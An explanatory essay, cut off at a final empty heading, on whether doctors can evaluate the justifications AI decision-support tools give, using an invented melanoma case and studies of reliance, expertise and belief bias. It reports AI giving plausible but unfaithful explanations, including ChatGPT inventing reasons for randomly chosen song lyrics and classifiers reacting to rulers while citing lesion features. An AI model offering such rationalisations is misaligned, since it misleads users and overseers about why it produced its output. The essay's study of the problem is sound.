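# Can users of AI decision support judge the reasons the machine gives?

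## What it means to evaluate a machine's justification

Decision support is software that gives a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Its medical uses include diagnosing breast cancer or melanoma, adjusting drug doses and predicting a patient's response to chemotherapy (Hildt, 2025, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*). Many decision support systems now display reasons beside the recommendation, as highlighted image regions, lists of influential factors or ordinary prose. These reasons are the system's justification, whether or not they reflect how it produced the recommendation.

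Regulators expect professionals to use the reasons a machine gives. US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, one condition is that the software lets clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that "decision support" is a misnomer, because most of these tools hand the doctor a ready-made conclusion and any support consists mainly of an algorithmic justification for it. If they are right, the usefulness of that support depends largely on what the doctor can do with the justification.

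### One mole and two reasons

Take an invented case. A patient has a small brown mole on the forearm. It is harmless, though nobody knows that yet. The doctor photographs it, and the software returns the label "melanoma" with a sentence of explanation: the lesion is asymmetrical and its border is irregular. (Software that analyses medical images falls outside the US exemption and remains a regulated device, but its user faces the same task.)

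The sentence looks like ordinary clinical reasoning. Asymmetry and border irregularity are the A and B of the ABCDE list, a memory aid for spotting melanoma with the naked eye. Doctors popularised the original four letters in the 1980s. *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* reports that one of the people behind the list described it as a simple tool to alert lay people and professionals to early melanoma. An alert is weaker than a diagnosis, and the doctor has several separate things to check.

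One question is whether the stated facts are true. The doctor can check by looking at the image, although specialists often disagree about what they see. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to pick the features that explained their diagnoses. The average overlap between two clinicians viewing the same image was only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

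Even if the mole really is asymmetrical, the doctor still has to judge how strongly that supports the conclusion. A sign supports a diagnosis to the extent that it is more common when the diagnosis is true than when it is false. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* cites an early study in which 96% of melanomas, but only 24% of benign lesions, were asymmetrical along two axes. Finding this asymmetry therefore multiplies the odds of melanoma by four. If one mole in a hundred at this clinic is a melanoma, the odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a chance of about 4%, which justifies a closer look but is far too low for a diagnosis.

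In other patients, the same sign barely helps to identify melanoma. Campos-do-Carmo, Nobre and colleagues (2021), in *Melanocytic lesions ≤ 6mm*, studied 481 small lesions that doctors had removed because they looked suspicious. Melanomas made up 25.6% of the whole group, 26.6% of the asymmetrical lesions and 26.9% of those with irregular borders. These figures need not conflict with the earlier ones, because the studies scored asymmetry differently and the Brazilian doctors had already selected lesions that looked suspicious, which probably captured much of the information the sign could add. But a doctor who reads "asymmetrical, irregular border" about a small, already suspicious mole learns almost nothing about whether it is a melanoma, even though both statements are true.

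The sentence also leaves out the remaining letters, which *Advances in melanoma* gives as colour variability, a diameter of 6 mm or more, and evolution, meaning recent change. A single photograph cannot show whether the mole has changed, but the patient may well know. The omission can even reverse the conclusion, because in the list of criteria that Chanda and colleagues compiled, an asymmetrical combination of patterns or colours counts as a sign of a *benign* mole when no other melanoma feature is present.

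Finally, the doctor might ask whether asymmetry and border affected the output. Image classifiers learn whatever correlates with the diagnosis in their training photographs. Chanda and colleagues mention rulers and surgical skin marks as known examples, presumably because doctors measure and mark the lesions that worry them. In many systems a second model produces the explanation, and Hildt points out that it only approximates the model that made the prediction. So the software may have relied on a ruler at the edge of the picture even though the explanation cited the border of the mole.

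A doctor with enough time, and with the patient in the room, can check whether the machine's stated reason is true, whether it supports the recommendation, and whether it omits anything important. Reading the reason more carefully will not reveal what caused the machine to produce it. Specialists cannot observe that cause directly either. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

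### Faithfulness, plausibility and rationalisation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's "plausibility", or how convincing it is to people, from its "faithfulness", or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce text that people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties that text to the decision it describes. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends this concern to large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, and argues that current research on them puts too much weight on plausibility.

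*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an objectively correct explanation is still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way. In the ruler case, the mole might have been a melanoma with every cited feature present, and the software might still have reacted to the ruler.

A rationalisation is a justification that makes a recommendation look well founded even though the stated reasons did not lead to it or do not support it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likens plausible AI explanations to the stories people construct afterwards to justify their actions, and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

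Rationalisations are easy to produce. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, wanted "bogus explanations", meaning explanations with no connection to any prediction. They picked a line from a Eurovision song at random, told ChatGPT that this line had the most influence on a prediction that the song would win or lose, and asked it to explain. They did this for both outcomes of every song. In one explanation, ChatGPT wrote that the line showed determination and perseverance, and praised the singer's emotive delivery, which a system using only the title, singer, country and lyrics could not have detected.

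Whether a justification is faithful to the model's actual reasoning may not matter much for the patient in the room, because a good argument for removing a mole is good whatever its source. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the model's reasoning aside and studies how the justification affects its reader. But doctors tend to treat the software's verdict as evidence in addition to the features it cites. If the software reached that verdict because there was a ruler in the photograph, the additional evidence is worthless. The next photograph may also contain a ruler, and a sound justification for this mole does not protect against an error there.

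### Right and wrong advice, sound and unsound reasons

We call reasons sound when the facts they cite are true and support the conclusion, and when they leave out nothing known about the case that would overturn the conclusion. Under this definition, advice can be right or wrong whether or not its reasons are sound.

| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | The user can safely follow both | A careful reader may reject good advice |
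| **Wrong advice** | Even a careful reader may follow the error | A careful reader can catch the error; a persuaded one follows it |

People worry most about wrong advice with unsound but persuasive reasons, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) ranks as perhaps worse than right advice with a failed explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how a doctor might follow flawed treatment advice simply because the explanation does not clash with the doctor's own understanding of the case. The mole example belongs in this part of the table. The machine's two reasons are true but weak and incomplete, so a doctor who knows how weak they are has a chance of catching the error.

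Correct advice with poor reasons gets less attention, but it can do just as much harm. If the mole had been a melanoma and the software had labelled it correctly but given a muddled explanation, a doctor who judged the explanation on its merits might have rejected the label and sent the patient home. Being good at criticising arguments would not have prevented this mistake.

Sound reasons can lead to wrong advice, and in medicine they regularly do, because good evidence is rarely conclusive. In the Brazilian study, a specialist with more than ten years' experience examined 481 lesions with a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for skin, and suspected melanoma in 432. Pathologists confirmed 114. Campos-do-Carmo and colleagues had reasonable grounds for removing the other 318 as well, since an unnecessary excision does far less harm than a missed cancer. Scrutinizing the reasons could not have identified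 those 318 without a biopsy.

### Acceptance and discrimination

Over-reliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Some researchers define over-reliance more strictly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it occurs only when the user first had the right answer and then gave it up for the machine's wrong one. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "negative consultation", and a switch from a wrong answer to correct advice a "positive consultation". The strict definition requires a record of the user's initial answer. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects melanoma before looking at the screen, then agrees with software that makes the same mistake. The doctor may not have relied on the software at all, but the broad definition counts this as over-reliance and the strict one does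 not, so rates from different experiments are not always comparable.

Automation bias can produce such errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a substitute for "vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the user misses something because the machine gave no prompt. A doctor who never examines the patient's back because the software flagged only the forearm commits an error of omission. According to the FDA guidance, urgency makes the bias worse. Users can also over-rely on a machine without automation bias, as when a doctor weighs wrong advice carefully and still finds it convincing.

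Discrimination is the user's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) bases its definition of appropriate reliance on this ability and on whether the user acts on it. Discrimination is easy to confuse with acceptance, which is how often the user follows the advice, correct or not.

Suppose software advises doctors whether to remove or leave each of 100 moles, and is right about 80 and wrong about 20. Because there are only two options, a doctor who rejects the advice is right exactly when the software is wrong. The developers then add an explanation, which makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

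| | Recommendation alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances of right advice (of 80) | 48 (60%) | 64 (80%) |
| Acceptances of wrong advice (of 20) | 4 (20%) | 8 (40%) |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 64 | 76 |
| Gap between the acceptance rates | 40 points | 40 points |

The doctors make 12 more correct decisions, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad, and they now follow twice as many of the machine's errors. The gain comes entirely from deferring more to a machine that is usually right. A doctor who accepted everything without reading it would score 80, higher than either group. Zhu and colleagues make the same point with a model that is right 90% of the time, so a user who accepts all its answers is also right 90% of the time.

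In general, if *p* is the share of advice that is right and an explanation raises both acceptance rates by *d*, accuracy gains *pd* on the right advice and loses (1 − *p*)*d* on the wrong advice, a net change of *d*(2*p* − 1). With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.2, this gives the 12-point gain described above. If the software had been right about only 40 of the 100 moles, the same effect on the same doctors would have lowered accuracy by four points, from 72 to 68.

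With a better explanation, doctors might accept 70 pieces of right advice and only 2 of wrong advice. They would still accept 72 in total, as before, but 88 of their final decisions would be correct. We can therefore learn little from acceptance rates alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which the AI was right 66.7% of the time. If people accept 66.7% of such advice, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they accept.

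Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, quantifies the distinction. Let *H* be the rate at which people say yes when yes is correct, *F* the rate when it is not, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes, is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. In the invented example, if acceptance counts as "yes", *d′* is about 1.1 with or without the explanation, while *c* drops from about 0.29 to −0.29.

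Something similar happens with real people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) had 290 participants judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups. But compared with people working alone, those who saw a bare recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation and uncertainty cues had one 0.34 lower, meaning that both groups settled for less evidence. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no more stable. The parallel with the moles is imperfect because *d′* here measures how well people did the task, which is not quite the same as how well they told right advice from wrong.

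In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of loss in people's decisions. The first comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and the second from failing to tell when to rely on it. When they reanalysed an earlier experiment, heat-map explanations and a plain statement of the AI's accuracy led to similar losses of the first kind, but people who saw the accuracy figure had smaller losses of the second kind. Evidence from dermatology is mixed. Chanda and colleagues found that explanations raised agreement without significantly raising accuracy, while a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points.

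*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the recommendation. On this view, the question is whether the reasons help users find the machine's errors, which is narrower than whether users like explanations, trust them or score better with them. To answer it, an experimenter has to include wrong advice, record how often people follow it with and without the reasons, and compare those rates with the rates for correct advice. Zhu and colleagues have formalized a comparison of this kind as a measure called error verifiability, which weights wrong and right answers equally.

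## Limits of knowledge: judging an argument from a better-informed source

A doctor can examine a mole to check whether its border is irregular, but this won't show how the software learned to weigh borders or whether it weighs them well. People faced the same problem with human experts long before computers gave advice, and philosophers have argued for decades about what it is reasonable to believe in that situation.

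### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these, but he has neither the time nor the ability to look into them all.

Hardwig argues that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still rationally believe it if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. He holds that this is true even if the layperson has never done the research, could not learn to do it, and cannot follow the evidence when the expert presents it. If it were false, a society's members would paradoxically become less rational as the society found out more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what they believed.

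But B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the evidence for the claim. A chain of trust therefore has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Experts depend on such chains too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

A layperson hoping to catch an expert's mistakes can raise objections, but only the expert is competent to judge them. B may therefore have to give up an objection that still seems sound. Hardwig allows exceptions when B has grounds to doubt A's honesty or neutrality, for instance because A has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such doubts matter more to laypeople than to A's peers, who can test the argument itself.

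Hardwig's argument does not apply to software unchanged. A doctor is not a layperson about moles, and often has information about the patient that the software lacks. More seriously, the argument requires A to have good reasons, and Hardwig ties expertise to sustained, systematic inquiry. A classifier that reacted to a ruler in the photograph has no good reason for its output. If the doctor is still rational to believe it, that trust must ultimately rest on the researchers who tested the software on moles with known diagnoses and counted how often it was right.

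### Five kinds of evidence about an adviser

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that laypeople can do better than trust blindly. He imagines a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' assessments of the two experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. A doctor with a machine adviser can try each of them.

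Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if the novice can. The same statement may be esoteric for a patient and exoteric for a doctor. A dermatologist can see that a mole is asymmetrical, but may not know that asymmetry means little in a small mole that already looks suspicious.

Someone who can judge both an argument's premises and the support they give its conclusion has what Goldman calls direct justification. Novices can rarely do this. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to try to settle the issue themselves, since the experts have the advantage of training.

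Goldman's alternative is indirect justification, in which a novice infers an expert's competence from how the expert argues. Suppose one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the first expert's superior knowledge may best explain the performance. Goldman puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply that way without knowing more.

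This inference is weak when the adviser is a machine, partly because there is usually no rival expert to rebut it. Its fluency is also weaker evidence of knowledge than a person's. A person who answers a hard objection at once has probably thought about it before, but a language model can answer just as smoothly when it has nothing to go on. ChatGPT did this when researchers asked it to explain why a randomly chosen lyric had determined how a song fared.

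**Agreement.** A second opinion helps only if it is to some degree independent of the first, and Goldman shows why with a little probability theory. Let *X* and *Y* stand for two advisers' assertions of a hypothesis *H*. Together they multiply the odds of *H* by

[*P*(*X* | *H*) / *P*(*X* | not-*H*)] × [*P*(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / *P*(*Y* | *X*, not-*H*)].

The left-hand ratio is the weight of the first opinion, and the right-hand ratio is the weight the second one adds. If the second adviser always copies the first, or follows the first 80% of the time whether or not the first is right, the right-hand ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing.

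Suppose a program flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles, at a clinic where one mole in a hundred is a melanoma. A flag raises the chance of melanoma from 1% to about 8%. A flag from a second, equally accurate program with independent errors raises it to 45%. But if the second program was trained on the same photographs and makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at 8%. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is false and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds for programs with identical errors, but a doctor will rarely know how far two programs' errors overlap.

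The formula also applies to the doctor who confirms the software's advice. The confirmation is evidence for the advice only if the doctor can tell right advice from wrong. In the earlier example of 100 moles, when the doctors saw only the recommendation, the advice they approved was right with odds of 12 to 1 (48 against 4). When they also saw the explanation, the odds fell to 8 to 1 (64 against 8). The explanation improved the doctors' overall score but made their approval weaker evidence that the advice was right.

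**Credentials.** Goldman treats a qualification as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. The nearest equivalent for software is a regulator's clearance or a published evaluation. People may read too much into these. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* of a "fallacy of composition", in which users take success at one task as a sign of general ability. Software that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may do badly on rarer diseases or on scans from a different population. We expect a radiologist who reads one kind of scan well to read others well, but have less reason to expect that of software.

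Goldman cites research which found that, among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A program has no financial interests, but its maker does, and the maker often supplies both the accuracy figures and the explanations. Academic claims also need checking. Lack and colleagues report that a systematic review of studies claiming that AI outperformed clinicians found very few with a design that could support the claim.

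According to Goldman, experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge today may become easy for anyone to judge later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others do not.

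Machines do best on this test because researchers can run the same program on thousands of stored images with known diagnoses, which they could hardly ask of a human specialist. Individual users learn less from their own experience. If the software calls a mole harmless and the doctor doesn't biopsy it, the doctor may never find out whether the software was right. An update can also make the program's past record a poor guide to the new version.

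### When an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

A user who has good evidence that an adviser is reliable must still decide what to do with their own opinion. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, gives a strict answer, modelling authority over belief on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. According to her "pre-emption thesis", the fact that an authority believes something replaces my other reasons for or against believing it, rather than being weighed with them. I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in which Zagzebski developed the theory, reports that she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a sufficiently accurate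 diagnostic program might also qualify.

An example shows the appeal of deferring to the software. Suppose that the software and a doctor each classify 100 moles as benign or malignant. The software is right about 80 and the doctor, working alone, is right about 70. They disagree about 30, of which the software gets 20 right and the doctor 10. Always deferring to the software gives 80 correct decisions, while choosing at random between the two answers whenever they disagree gives 75 on average. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overruling the software improves the results only when more than half of the overrulings are correct. The doctor's confidence is not enough to justify overruling it, since the doctor was presumably also confident about many of the 20 moles that only the software got right.

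If the doctor takes the software's verdict pre-emptively, its justification has no role, because the doctor has stopped weighing reasons, including the software's. Critics object that this discards too much. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding (2016)* describes cases in which a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. It would be strange for a dermatologist who had correctly diagnosed a melanoma to drop the evidence for it as soon as the software agreed. Philosophers also discuss a trusted doctor who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority, but can notice the problem only by continuing to use some judgement of their own. On the rival view, the authority's word is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

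Some users seem to defer to AI in the way Zagzebski describes, but without the justification she requires. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians saw AI explanations that conflicted with known medical facts. Some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, would call this strong automation bias, meaning that people follow the system despite being aware of evidence against it. In the weak form, they never look at the evidence. An explanation that shows users contrary evidence might correct the weak form, but it would do little for people who see the evidence and assume that the machine knows better.

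### The feeling of having understood

A doctor who does examine the machine's reasons still has to decide when to stop. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that people often keep thinking while they feel confused and take a sense of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. He does not regard this as laziness, since nobody has time to investigate everything fully and a quick signal is useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

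People can feel that they understand a subject when they don't. Someone who understands a subject can see how its parts connect, explain new cases and pass the explanation on. A counterfeit of understanding only has to make people feel that they can do these things until they stop looking for flaws. Its maker has an advantage over honest inquirers, who have to get things right. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which account for every event with a single story, and the scores that institutions use to measure complicated things. He describes the satisfying sense of connection he got at one university where he worked, where entering a class's test results automatically updated claims about the whole university's success.

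Nobody has to intend the deception. If a company tested several styles of explanation and kept the one that doctors found clearest, it would be selecting for the feeling of understanding. In the mole example, a doctor who recognises asymmetry and border irregularity from the ABCDE list may feel that the case makes sense and not ask the patient whether the mole has changed.

Nguyen notes that we also take the ability to explain things clearly as a sign of expertise. A clear but mistaken justification can therefore interfere with both routes Goldman describes, because it can lead readers to stop examining the argument early and make the adviser look more competent.

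Nguyen offers his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, although psychologists have found that people more readily accept statements that are easy to process. He cites an analysis showing that this habit serves people well when they meet more true statements than false ones. A doctor whose software is right 80% of the time is in that position, so she will usually be right to trust its clear explanations and will have little reason to stop before it makes an error.

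Nguyen suggests that people defend themselves by learning to be suspicious of ideas that seem too satisfying, as many have learned to be wary of food engineered to be irresistible. This may be hard. Nie (2024) argues in *The dark side of clarity* that an experience of clarity can sometimes causally compel belief. Correct advice also often comes with a clear explanation, so a doctor who grew suspicious of every clear explanation would reject more good advice along with the bad, without getting better at telling them apart.

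### Relying on tested accuracy

If users struggle to judge a machine's reasons, perhaps they should rely on its test results. According to Lack and colleagues, the philosopher Alex London argued for this in 2019. Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing precisely how they work, because good clinical studies show that the drugs are effective. London holds that the case for using an AI tool should rest on the same kind of evidence, and that people who demand explanations misunderstand what justifies its use. Lack and colleagues also cite Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who argued in a 2021 paper that common explanation methods may not give people what they want in individual decisions and are no substitute for rigorous validation. Durán and Jongsma, and Babic and colleagues, defended related positions the same year.

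One objection is that average accuracy doesn't show which cases the software gets wrong. If it judges 80 of every 100 moles correctly, the doctor has the same 80% figure for every mole, but must decide about a particular one. The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because doctors use what they know about how a drug works to anticipate exceptions. If the kidneys clear a drug from the body, a doctor can expect it to build up in a patient with kidney failure, even if the trial included no such patients.

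Defenders of tested accuracy can answer that knowledge of a mechanism helps only when it is correct, so an unfaithful explanation doesn't help a doctor predict when the software will fail. They can also measure accuracy separately for different kinds of case. Lack and colleagues say that users should ideally know in which kinds of case errors are more likely, and that this requires measuring performance, not explainability. Suppose the software is right about 72 of 80 large moles but only 8 of 20 small ones. A doctor who is right 70% of the time on both kinds can defer on the large moles and ignore the software on the small ones. Without reading any explanation, the doctor would then make 86 correct decisions out of 100 on average, against 80 for deferring throughout.

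This reply solves much of the problem, but it has limits. Finer categories contain fewer cases, so the results for each are less certain. A score of 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 19% to 64%. That range is entirely below the doctor's 70%, so ignoring the software on small moles still looks right, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the test had included only five small moles and the software had got two right, the range would be about 5% to 85%, and the doctor could not be sure of doing better alone. Somebody also has to think of the right categories. Nobody would report separate results for photographs with rulers until they suspected that rulers mattered. Within each category, the original problem remains, because the doctor still cannot tell which of the large moles are the 8 that the software got wrong.

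To find those, the doctor needs information about the particular case, and much of it will come from the patient rather than the machine. But a justification can help if it points to something the doctor can check, such as a feature that turns out not to be there. The tested-accuracy position allows this, provided someone also tests the explanations.

### Should developers hide the reasoning?

Lack and colleagues go further and propose that developers and trainers should discourage people from asking AI models for reasons. They are mainly concerned with the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. They accept that it can make answers more accurate and would keep it as an internal technique, but they worry about showing it to users, who often see only a summary or a label such as "planning" or "evaluating".

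They argue that this display leads to deference in two stages. Text that reads like deliberation makes the system seem like something that thinks. That alone does not make people defer to it, since we would not trust every thinking being to calculate a drug dose. But many people also believe that computers are objective and more capable than they are. Together, these impressions make the machine look like an expert whose judgement could replace the user's own. Users then treat the chain of thought as the expert's reasoning, even though it may not reflect what produced the answer.

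Making chains of thought faithful would not fully answer this argument. Lack and colleagues point out that a model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer, and the user may still accept the answer. They cite research in which certain explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

The evidence does not yet support such a general recommendation. Lack and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from everyday use remains largely anecdotal, and much of their clinical evidence concerns other kinds of explanation. They also cite dermatology experiments in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were less swayed by incorrect advice. Hiding the reasons may do little for users who already think the machine is superior, because they can defer to a bare verdict just as easily. It would also deprive a competent doctor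 of any facts in the reasons that could be checked.

The proposal is also in tension with the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its advice. A developer could perhaps satisfy both by hiding the chain of thought and showing the patient data and published studies behind the advice, which the clinician could check independently.

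## Limits of reasoning: how people check arguments

A doctor who has confirmed the facts in a machine's justification still has to judge whether those facts support the machine's conclusion. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for decades, mostly with short arguments that require no specialist knowledge. Their participants could often tell good arguments from bad but did not always make the effort.

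### Belief bias

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short passages in the style of news articles and asked them whether a stated conclusion must be true if everything in the passage was true. Half of the conclusions followed from the passage, and both halves included believable and unbelievable conclusions.

One invalid argument ran roughly as follows. Nothing addictive is cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises would also hold in a world where expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. The students accepted the four kinds of conclusion at these rates:

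| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

This tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true is called belief bias. The students still took logic into account. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 38 to 49 percentage points more often when the argument was valid, but believable ones only 0 to 24 points more often. Believable conclusions therefore made the students more likely to accept an argument and worse at telling whether it was valid. The bias remained in the third experiment, even though the instructions stressed that only conclusions that followed logically should count.

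Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two explanations of belief bias. One is "selective scrutiny", in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion hard to believe. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, and accept a believable one as long as the premises do not contradict it. A doctor could make either mistake. In the second case, the doctor might accept a diagnosis of melanoma because it is compatible with a mole's asymmetry, even though harmless moles can also be asymmetrical.

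The bias did not seem to divide people into logical and illogical thinkers. In the third experiment, each student saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one argument, 9 accepted the other, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected that one. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found the same effect of belief in 157 people, who were slower and less accurate when belief conflicted with logic.

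### The illusion of explanatory depth

Nguyen's worry that people stop thinking once something feels clear matters more because that feeling is often wrong, as the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

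According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated their understanding of mechanisms higher before they wrote explanations of them than afterwards. They overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found this overestimation, called the illusion of explanatory depth, in experts as well as novices.

The ratings may fall partly because failing to explain one thing makes people more modest about their knowledge of other things, and not only because they discover particular gaps. Meyers et al. (2023) ran three preregistered studies for *Broad effects of shallow understanding* and found that people who had tried to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about how snow forms.

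These experiments concern what people think they know before anyone has explained it to them, so they do not show that reading a machine's justification creates an illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes a link, but it is still a hypothesis. People may count what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge, and their belief in a source's authority may make a shallow explanation seem deep.

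### Reasons with nothing in them

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people notice when a reason is empty. Researchers asked 120 people at a university photocopier to let them go first, giving no reason, a real one (being in a rush) or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real one and 93% when given the empty one. When the researcher had more pages, the figures were 24%, 42% and 24%.

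The empty reason had no effect when the favour was large enough to be a real inconvenience, so the study does not show that any "because" will do, though people often cite the small-favour result as proof of that. The study was also small, with an average of 20 people in each of its six conditions, and letting a stranger go first depends as much on politeness as on judging an argument.

*mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that a study on mindlessness has 1,514 citations and discusses how readily people have accepted it. The post also mentions four follow-up studies that Folkes published in 1985. Folkes found that people were less willing to give way to someone who just didn't want to wait than to someone who felt ill, which suggests they were listening to the reason.

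In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested something closer to reading a justification. They showed people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation said that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one merely restated the finding: people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which explained nothing further. This addition led 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students to rate bad explanations higher. The 48 experts did not rate bad explanations higher when they included it, and they rated good ones lower.

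Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test online with 430 people in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. They again found that the irrelevant neuroscience mostly impressed those with less expertise. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on lay people. In their classroom experiment, with 887 biology and biochemistry students, the neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation.

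A more basic problem is that participants in the online study gave bad explanations positive ratings on average, although these explained nothing. On a scale from −3 to 3, the bad explanations averaged 0.20 and the good ones 0.89. The gap was not significantly wider among experts, some of whom gave circular explanations two or three points. Väth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts did much better, averaging 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones, so it remains unclear how much expertise helps.

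All these figures measure how satisfying people found an explanation, and a dissatisfied reader may still follow the advice. But they suggest that a justification can satisfy readers without giving them a reason. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also prefer explanations that are longer, mention more causes or include an empty label for the phenomenon. A language model can easily write explanations with all three features.

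### Why people may judge arguments better than they make them

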